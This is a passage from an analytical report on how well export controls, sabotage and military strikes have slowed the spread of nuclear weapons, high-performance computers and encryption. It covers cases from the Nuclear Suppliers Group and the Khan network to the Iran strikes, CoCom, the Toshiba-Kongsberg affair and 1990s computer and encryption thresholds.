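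Making the material is also the hardest part to hide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, explains that enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large plants, while a team can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrate on the material.

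### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The group maintains a "trigger list" of equipment and materials designed for nuclear use. Exporting anything on the list triggers a requirement that the buyer accept IAEA inspections. Members also promise restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers that accept inspections. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq, the group added a second list for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals.

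The group cannot punish anyone. As Montgomery describes, suppliers adopt the rules voluntarily, write them into their own laws, and rely on their own customs officers and courts to enforce them. Members can also set the rules aside for political reasons, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

### Fourteen transfers

Governments have helped each other with enrichment and reprocessing surprisingly often. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig counted at least 14 transfers of the technology between 1958 and 2002, in data that Montgomery charts. The table sorts the twelve recipients by the outcome of that help.

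| Outcome | Recipients, with suppliers and dates |
|---|---|
| Built weapons | China (Soviet Union, 1958–60), Israel (France, 1959–65), Pakistan (France, 1974–82; China, 1981–86), North Korea (Pakistan, 1997–2002) |
| Adopted the technology but built no weapons | Japan (France, 1971–74), Taiwan (France, 1975), Brazil (West Germany, later Germany, 1979–94), Iran (China, 1984–95; Pakistan, 1987–95), Algeria (China, 1986–91) |
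| Never properly adopted it | Iraq (Italy, 1976–78), Egypt (France, 1980–82), Libya (Pakistan, 1997–2001) |

A third of the recipients built weapons, and the help may have mattered less to them than the table suggests. China had planned to use plutonium in its first bomb and switched to enriched uranium because of Soviet assistance, but it could probably have tested a plutonium bomb at about the same time without help. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor rather than uranium from Pakistani centrifuges. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, South Africa and India all built weapons without a transfer of this kind.

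Montgomery concludes that few of the transfers seem to have sped up the recipient's weapons programme. This weakens the case for supplier controls, because refusing to sell technology that rarely speeds up a programme probably rarely delays one.

Israel is the main exception. France set out to provide every technical component of a plutonium programme, and hundreds of French employees worked on it, including engineers experienced in running large projects. When France ended most of its assistance, the Israelis struggled to replace it. Supplier controls probably do the most good when they stop a country from importing a whole plant along with the people who know how to run it.

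Only two of the 14 transfers, West Germany's to Brazil and France's to Egypt, came from countries that were members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time. That count overstates the group's success, because five of the transfers began by 1975, the year it first met, and it had no chance to stop those. Six of the 14 came from China and Pakistan, which were outside the group and had earlier received help themselves. The established exporters became more careful, and some of their former customers took over the trade.

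The data list only completed transfers, so they also leave out sales that never happened. In 1976, for example, American pressure ended South Korea's plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Theft is missing too, although Pakistan's centrifuge programme began with it.

### The Khan network and three of its customers

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and knowledge of who made the parts. Pakistan then built a network of foreign suppliers for its own bomb, and Khan later used the same network to sell to other countries. A Malaysian firm made centrifuge casings for Libya. It could do so partly because casings are fairly simple, and much easier to make than the key internal parts. Khan paid Swiss, British and German nationals to arrange manufacturing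 and shipping.

Libya, Iran and North Korea all bought from Pakistan, with very different results.

Libya did little more than unpack a few parts. It lacked the engineers and industry to use them. Gaddafi's government did not trust its own scientists and had already fallen for swindlers offering quick routes to a bomb. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up the programme two months later.

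Iran did better. It relied for years on the P-1, an inferior early centrifuge design from Pakistan, then ran its own experiments and improved on the design.

North Korea imports a technology and then learns to design and produce its own version, often changing it considerably. This gives its engineers tacit knowledge that they could not have bought. Montgomery thinks that the way a country adopts a technology, more than the way it first acquires it, determines how fast it advances. North Korea's government is as centred on one ruler as Gaddafi's was, and such governments tend to pursue nuclear weapons more often and succeed less. But North Korea, like China before it, managed to shield its nuclear programme from the way it ran everything else.

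Whether a state builds a bomb depends on motive as well as competence. Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany all explored the idea and went no further, which Montgomery attributes largely to the lack of a clear reason to continue. Supplier controls don't explain much of their restraint.

### Kemp's objection, and how much delay controls bought

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, thinks policymakers rely far too much on controlling supply. His paper *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that nearly every state could now build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without any material that export controls could cover. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that the study covered 21 centrifuge programmes, and MIT News' *3 Questions* says existing policies would not have stopped them. Kemp adds that secret centrifuge plants are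 extremely hard to detect, and suggests that governments may have to work on states' motives instead.

The history supports much of this, but a country that can build a simple centrifuge can't necessarily build a good one. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Urenco's early aluminium and steel machines did one unit of separation work a year or less, while its later carbon-fibre models approached 100. A country limited to the simplest design might need a hundred times as many machines for the same output, which would mean more buildings, more power, more breakdowns and probably a greater chance of detection. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all sought foreign designs and parts at some risk of exposure, so they evidently thought these would save them something.

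Buying equipment abroad also alerts other governments to a possible enrichment programme. North Korea seems to have ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges, and samples it later gave American officials carried traces of highly enriched uranium. But such purchases can be misread. The Bush administration cited Iraq's orders for aluminium tubes in its case for the 2003 invasion, but those tubes were for rockets.

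Nobody has a reliable figure for how much delay the controls caused. North Korea, a prime target, took 20 to 25 years to get the bomb, whereas China, with some Soviet help, needed about ten. The difference can't all be due to controls. North Korea was poor, and an agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight of those years, from 1994 to 2002. A fair guess is that supplier controls delayed competent and determined states by several years, and states like Libya, which could not make the parts itself, by much longer. It is hard to name a state with good engineers and a lasting wish for the bomb that gave up because it couldn't import what it needed.

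The economic cost has been small, since a handful of enrichment plants can serve most of the world's reactors. The political drawbacks are larger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes the criticism that the nuclear regime divides the world into a club of advanced states and everyone else. Secrecy can also slow a country's own research. After the United States falsely accused Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of leaking weapon designs, the laboratory added cumbersome security measures. Montgomery thinks these measures probably did more to slow innovation at Los Alamos than in any other country.

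### Osirak and Stuxnet

When controls fail, a government can try to destroy what a rival has acquired. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad, because Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Iraq never rebuilt it, and supporters of preventive strikes often cite the raid as a success.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 and reached a more mixed verdict. Before the raid, Iraqi scientists were exploring their options without a real weapons programme. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. By a widely repeated estimate, its staff grew from about 400 people to 7,000. Losing the reactor pushed Iraq towards uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route. But a decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build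 a bomb, and inspectors had largely missed the programme. Only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

So the raid delayed the plutonium route but seems to have hastened the decision to build a weapon. Saddam might have ordered a bomb anyway, since he was already at war with Iran. Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, which North Korea had helped to build, turned out better. Syria did not replace the reactor, though the civil war that broke out four years later may also have prevented it from doing so. Both targets were single buildings that depended on foreign builders, and programmes of that kind are the easiest to bomb.

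Sabotage can damage a nuclear program without an open attack. Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010, and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel. It infected the equipment controlling centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and changed their speed until some failed, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges.

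American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. But Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought the worm might even have benefited Iran on balance. Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium throughout. The sabotage also spread a weapon, because the worm reached about 100,000 computers around the world, where anyone could take it apart and learn from it.

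### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

By 2025 Iran had endured decades of export controls, sanctions and sabotage. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*). A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits, eventually enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

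Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. They argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). But the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, told the IAEA's board in September 2026 that there was no credible civilian reason to accumulate so much uranium.

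When the June strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The stock probably survived the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA can no longer say how much there is or where it is.

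The IAEA also cannot say what capacity Iran has left. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency cannot count Iran's centrifuges either, because in February 2021, before the strikes, inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran could rebuild.

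Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, and cancelled them in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution on its programme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran. Iran argues that the attacks, and the threat of more, make normal inspections impossible. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board in November 2026 that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*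 reports that Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad as part of any deal.

The strikes almost certainly delayed any large-scale return to enrichment, but it is less clear whether they delayed a bomb. In the count of 1,000 atoms above, only four more must be removed to take uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade, so a small hidden plant would be enough if Iran can still reach its stock. In October 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that Iran must make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity to end the war, which suggests that the strikes did not remove all of it.

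There is a reasonable case for the strikes, since Iran had no good civilian use for the material and inspectors could not have stopped it if it had decided to build a weapon. But the strikes have so far led to a second war and the loss of nearly everything inspectors knew. Iran also has more reason to want a bomb than it did in early June 2025, much as Iraq did after Osirak. Because any visible rebuilding invites another attack, Iran has a strong incentive to rebuild in secret, as Bas and Coe's model would predict.

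### Living with states that have the bomb

Once a state has nuclear weapons, its rivals have to rely on containment, which has a better record than Montgomery's claim suggests. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and deterrence and luck are probably both part of the reason. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing weapons above ground, and from 1972 they limited their missiles. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes.

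Containment has also made prevention easier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the United States and the Soviet Union had to reach a rough stability between themselves before they could cooperate on keeping the bomb from others. On their account, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread.

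American alliances also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own nuclear weapons, and the threat of losing American protection helped to stop South Korea from building them in the 1970s. These alliances may have done more than the trigger list to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

Containment does not remove every danger from a new nuclear state. The United States built its 44 missile interceptors mainly because of North Korea, but Russia and China worry that the interceptors might one day weaken their own deterrents. Even a weak state with a small arsenal can therefore disturb relations between much larger nuclear powers, which is a fair argument for prevention.

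### AI as an aid to hiding and to finding

For most of the period since the Cold War, states trying to detect nuclear weapons programs have had an advantage over states trying to hide them, and Allison and Herzog ask whether AI will change that. A state that wants the option of a bomb can hedge by building up civilian technology and putting off the decision, hide its weapons work, or sprint for a weapon in the open. Its choice depends partly on how likely it is to get caught.

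AI could help a state hide a nuclear programme by replacing scarce experts and supplying some of the tacit knowledge whose absence has held programmes back. Combined with 3D printing, it might also let a state make parts that it could not safely order from abroad. But analysts already use AI to look for such programmes, by searching satellite images and picking out suspicious purchases in trade records. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

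Allison and Herzog express the balance as an index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P is a state's ability to evade detection, and D is everyone else's ability to detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, which puts the index at −30. A state has better odds of staying hidden once the index rises above zero. The starting values reflect the general view that detection is ahead today and are not measurements.

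To see why the pace matters, suppose P grows by 25 per cent a year and D stays at 50. P overtakes D after about four years. If a scandal prompts governments to improve detection by 30 per cent, to 65, that delays the crossover by only a little over a year. The growth rate is invented, and Allison and Herzog expect the growth in P to level off eventually. But big improvements in detection have tended to follow crises. The IAEA gained wider powers of inspection, under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, only after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. These powers apply only in states that consent, and Iran stopped observing the protocol in 2021.

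Montgomery is more optimistic, and suggested in 2025 that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is different because most states already have people who know how to use it. They point to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. They are probably right about this, given how widely people now use AI. But if Kemp is right that nearly any state can already design a basic centrifuge, AI lowers a barrier that was not very high. AI may make more difference to how well a state can hide a plant.

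Some signs of enrichment are still hard to hide. Montgomery points out that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Buying the special metal powders needed to print them would also leave purchase records. But detection has limits too. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. AI could track those vehicles more closely, but inspectors would have to go inside to find out whether the uranium is still there.

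## Machine tools, computers and encryption: Western export controls from 1949 to 2000

For half a century, Western governments tried to keep not only nuclear technology but also the best machine tools, computers and software from the Soviet Union and its allies. NATO could not match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons, so in the early 1950s it chose to rely on better technology, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains. To protect that lead, Western governments restricted exports of civilian goods that could improve Soviet weapons.

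### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Japan and most of the rest of NATO had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia later brought the membership to 17. The committee was not based on a treaty and probably had no written agreement. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, mentions a suggestion that publicity might have forced some members to leave.

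American aid held the committee together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the Eastern bloc. Under American law, any country that sold embargoed goods to communist states could lose its aid. Washington never cut off a country's aid for this reason, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

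CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued little over arms and nuclear materials. The industrial list covered dual-use goods and had three parts: goods that members would not sell without permission, goods they would sell only in fixed quantities, and goods whose use they would monitor after the sale. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 149 by 1976. The CIA attributed the loosening through 1979 to Soviet progress, members' appetite for trade, and suppliers outside the committee.

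A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to request an exception, and any other member could veto it. In 1977 the committee had 1,087 requests before it, approved 836 and refused only 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, though it had made 419 of the 1,087 requests itself. Computers made up 63 per cent of the approved sales by value. The number of refusals is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because firms had no reason to apply for sales that Washington was sure to block.

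CoCom could not punish a member that ignored it. Governments openly overrode it only about a dozen times in 30 years, but they often kept awkward cases away from it. They also suspected each other of using security as cover for commercial rivalry. In 1978 President Carter stopped the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. A French company got the contract, and Carter reversed his decision the next year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting any exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

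The best evidence that CoCom delayed anything concerns computers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the American government, called the computer controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which the Soviet bloc had secretly obtained and used a powerful Western machine. The fastest computer that Soviet industry put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations a second. The American Cray-1, first delivered in 1976, had a peak of 160 million. The gap was about ten years, but the controls were not its only cause. Soviet factories could not make good enough chips, and Soviet institutes spread their efforts over many designs that seldom became usable machines.

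### Eight milling machines for Leningrad

CoCom's most famous failure involved submarine propellers. A propeller makes noise when bubbles form on its blades and collapse, and smoother, more precisely curved blades create fewer bubbles. Cutting such blades takes a large milling machine that can move its tool along several axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more independent axes.

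In the mid-1970s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, refused to sell advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the company then saw a French rival, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. When Soviet officials hinted at new business in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told the export manager to "do what had to be done" to get it.

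King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) sets out what happened next:

1. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, and C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the deal.
2. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.
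3. The company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad.
4. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers and software that steered the machines. It told its own government that they were for less advanced equipment.
5. The machines went to the Baltic factory in Leningrad, which had two of them installed by December 1983.
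6. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in April 1983, with five axes each, for $10.7 million. It disguised them as drilling machines, and all four were working by late 1984.

Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then informed CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the reason. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the first sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out.

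Critics claimed that the machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and put the damage to the US Navy at between $1 billion and $100 billion. The Soviet Union had paid about $28 million for the machines, so the estimates range from about 36 to 3,600 times the price. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as recovering the lost advantage, which might mean buying some better sonar or a whole new class of submarines, and the navy would have bought some of this equipment anyway.

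It is also doubtful that these eight machines were the main reason Soviet submarines became quieter. The Victor III was already much quieter than its predecessors when it entered service in the late 1970s, before any of the machines arrived. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, is widely thought to have warned the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could track its boats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment for the same job. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* covered a Norwegian investigation, which found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Much of this equipment ended up at military sites.

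The 140 machines reduce Toshiba's share of the blame but make CoCom look worse. In a message of September 1987, now at the Reagan Library, President Reagan argued that the underlying problem was weak national controls, which allied governments had to fix. A ban agreed in Paris depended on checks by trade officials in Tokyo or Oslo, who in this case had believed what exporters wrote on a form.

The effect on strategic stability is less clear than the effect on the US Navy. In the 1980s the navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines from the start of a war, even a conventional one. Quieter propellers on those submarines would have made the Soviet ability to retaliate more secure, which is good for first-strike stability. But quieter attack submarines would have been more dangerous to American missile submarines and aircraft carriers. The damage estimates measured only the loss of military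 advantage, not the effect on stability.

### What the controls cost in 1985

In January 1987, a National Academies panel published the best-known estimate of the controls' cost, $9.3 billion and 188,000 American jobs in 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported that Richard Perle, who oversaw export controls at the Pentagon, denounced the study and its authors.

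The figure has six parts and came from *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a report to the panel by the economist Finan.

| Part of the estimate | Billions of dollars, 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost exports to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Paperwork and compliance | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Sales refused a licence | 0.5 |
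| Lost profits | 0.5 |

The largest part of Finan's estimate rests on a single product, the analytic instruments that laboratories use to identify substances. The United States had loosened and then tightened its rules on these instruments, and trade data suggested that American controls cost exporters 7 to 12 per cent of their sales. Finan took 10 per cent as the loss on individually licensed exports to CoCom countries and raised it by about a quarter for other Western buyers. The average loss was about 11.5 per cent of $33 billion in exports, or $3.8 billion. He assumed half that rate for exports under bulk licences, which added $1.5 billion, and a tenth of that rate for goods that needed no application, which added $0.6 billion.

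For communist countries, he assumed that American firms could have won 10 per cent of a $14.4 billion market then held by Western Europe and Japan. He estimated the job losses by multiplying the $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars.

Finan called the result conservative, because it left out long-term effects and the sales of foreign firms that used American parts. But it may be too high, because it counts some of the money twice by adding lost sales to the profits and research spending those sales would have funded. *Export Controls*, a report for Congress (Elwell, 2000), points out that lost sales also overstate the harm to a whole economy, because the workers and factories that would have made the exports usually make something else, a little less profitably. Elwell judged the real loss to be between 5 and 35 per cent of lost exports, most likely 10 to 15 per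 cent. On Finan's $7.3 billion, that is roughly $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion a year, a very small part of the American economy. Elwell added that controls might also slow long-term growth, which would cost far more, but found the evidence uncertain.

About four-fifths of the lost exports would have gone to friendly countries, where buyers disliked American delays and needing Washington's permission to resell anything with American parts. Some 94 per cent of licensed trade was in goods below the highest level of military importance. The United States could therefore have avoided much of this cost while keeping controls on the most militarily important goods.

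### The window for a computer threshold

CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. It had more members, including Russia, and they could not veto each other's sales. By then, deciding which computers to control was the harder problem.

American rules defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). In 1991 the United States and Japan, then the only major makers, set the threshold at 195 Mtops. Ordinary workstations soon exceeded it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee complained that the company's workstations now counted as supercomputers. The threshold rose to 1,500 Mtops in February 1994.

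Goodman and colleagues wanted a rule to replace this bargaining. They argued that controls make sense only if three things are true: some important military task needs a powerful computer, a hostile country could actually carry out that task, and governments can control the computers in question. The first and last of these set limits on the threshold, T:

L ≤ T < A

L is the performance of the best computer that a hostile country can get regardless of controls, either by making it or by buying it on the open market. A is the lowest performance above L that an important military task needs. A threshold below L restricts sales of computers that the country can get anyway, while a threshold above A allows the export of computers capable of an important military task. If L rises above what every important military task needs, no threshold is worth having.

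To find L, the researchers looked at how hard each machine was to track. A Cray supercomputer was large, cost millions of dollars and needed the maker's engineers to install it. Workstation makers sold thousands of machines through dealers and often did not know the final customer. Buyers could also order a machine with a few processors and add more later. The researchers assumed that such a model escaped control about two years after its launch. To find A, they asked the people who did the military work how small a computer they could manage with.

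| Year | L, in Mtops | Next group of military tasks | Room for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | From 7,000: developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | From 7,000: the same | 2,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 (forecast) | From 10,000: military weather forecasts, drone sensors, simulating nuclear blasts | 2,400 |
| By 2000 | Over 16,000 (forecast) | From about 20,000: some mobile sensor systems | Under 4,000 |

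The 1,500 threshold then in force was well below L, so it burdened exporters without any security benefit. A threshold just under 7,000 would have worked in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 L was due to pass 7,000, and governments would have had to stop protecting the tasks at that level and raise the threshold to just below the next group. A workable threshold was still possible, but each increase left fewer tasks to protect. Many tasks were already beyond the reach of controls. A country could design a working nuclear weapon on a computer that anyone could buy, and about two-thirds of the weapons research programmes examined could use networks of ordinary machines.

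Networked workstations were a poor substitute for supercomputers on some tasks. In one test, a network of workstations ran a weather model four times more slowly than a single Cray processor, and using more than eight machines hardly increased the speed. Slow processing can make a forecast too late to use, and a large network of workstations would not fit in an aircraft.

The Clinton administration broadly followed the Stanford study. From January 1996, civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India could get computers of up to 7,000 Mtops without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. The auditors thought the Stanford study had not proved that the computers were uncontrollable, and criticised it for not examining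 how hostile countries might use them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) complained that the government had still not defined "uncontrollable" or "widely available".

The auditors' argument was reasonable, since L depends on how much effort a government will put into tracking machines. But policing dealers was difficult. In 1996 and 1997 both of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without licences, and IBM's Russian subsidiary later paid $8.5 million in fines for its role in the sales. Russia could make better use of the computers than most countries, because simulating a nuclear explosion depends on data from real tests, which Russia had.

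The forecast of rapid progress was right. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops by 2004. By then a home computer could match the machines that the 1995 study had wanted to keep from foreign armies. A 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". By 2002 the threshold for China and Russia stood at 190,000 Mtops.

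The computer controls also encouraged a new producer. India bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting in the 1980s, but the conditions of sale kept its other scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by linking together processors that anyone could buy. In 1992 they unveiled the Param, with a peak of 1.5 billion calculations a second, and within a few years they had installed more than 30 Param systems, some of them in Russia, Germany and Canada. American controls on AI chips since 2022 also rely on performance thresholds and face the same problem of a lower limit that keeps moving.

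### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 American law treated most of it as a munition, because the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to go on reading foreign communications. The government did let companies export weak versions, and for much of the 1990s the usual limit was a 40-bit key. Strength depends largely on the length of the key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer that could test every 40-bit key in an hour would need seven and a half years to test every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to test every 128-bit key.

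By the Stanford rule, this threshold was too low from the start. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad, and its next version used a 128-bit method designed in Switzerland. L was therefore already far above anything the NSA could break by trying keys. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

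Meanwhile the permitted products became less secure. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. In July 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption, and foreign firms could sell it to them. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The German government paid for work on a free alternative to PGP.

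The White House had tried a compromise in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but left a copy of each key with the government. Hardly anyone wanted it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code was a form of speech and that the licensing rules restricted it unlawfully, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills on encryption exports that year, which Elwell describes as part of a general push to loosen controls. In January 2000 the government largely gave in, letting companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after one technical review and letting programmers post free source code online if they notified the government. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, place this outcome at the end of a decades-long debate.

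The controls had been expensive, and they could not keep strong encryption from a determined government. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 that they would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Industry used such figures to lobby for change, and they are probably too high for the reasons Elwell gives. The harm to security is easier to demonstrate. Companies built the weak "export-grade" option into their products, and many products kept it after the law changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick about a third of encrypted websites, including the NSA's own, into using it.

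Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so the export controls probably kept a large amount of ordinary traffic readable to the NSA for several years longer. How valuable that access was remains secret.

Governments then found other ways to read encrypted messages. A British law of 2000 allowed the authorities to order people to hand over their encryption keys. American agencies relied more on court orders to companies and on breaking into phones and computers, where they could read messages before encryption or after decryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included weakening commercial encryption products. These methods are a form of containment, and they preserved much of the NSA's access after strong encryption had spread, although deliberately weakened products also create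 openings for other countries' spies.

Controls on supercomputers held for about 40 years, while those on encryption software fell within nine years of PGP's release, because the two technologies differed in what each new user needed from a supplier. Military importance does not explain the gap, since intelligence agencies cared about both. Anyone who wanted a supercomputer needed a delivery from one of a handful of firms in two countries, followed by years of help from its engineers, so governments had many chances to refuse. Once a single copy of an encryption program was abroad, everyone else could copy it. Milling machines fell in between. They were too big to smuggle in a suitcase, but firms in at least five countries sold them, and a shipyard needed only a few. The controls on supercomputers stopped working when buyers learned to assemble the same computing power from parts on general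 sale.

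## Armed drones: export restraint that other sellers undercut

Drones spread as supercomputers had, but faster. In 2001 almost no country except the United States could fire a missile from a remotely piloted aircraft. By 2025 Ukraine was hitting nuclear-capable Russian bombers with small drones built largely from civilian parts. For most of the years in between, the United States would sell its armed drones only to a few close allies, under a rule that governments had written for missiles.

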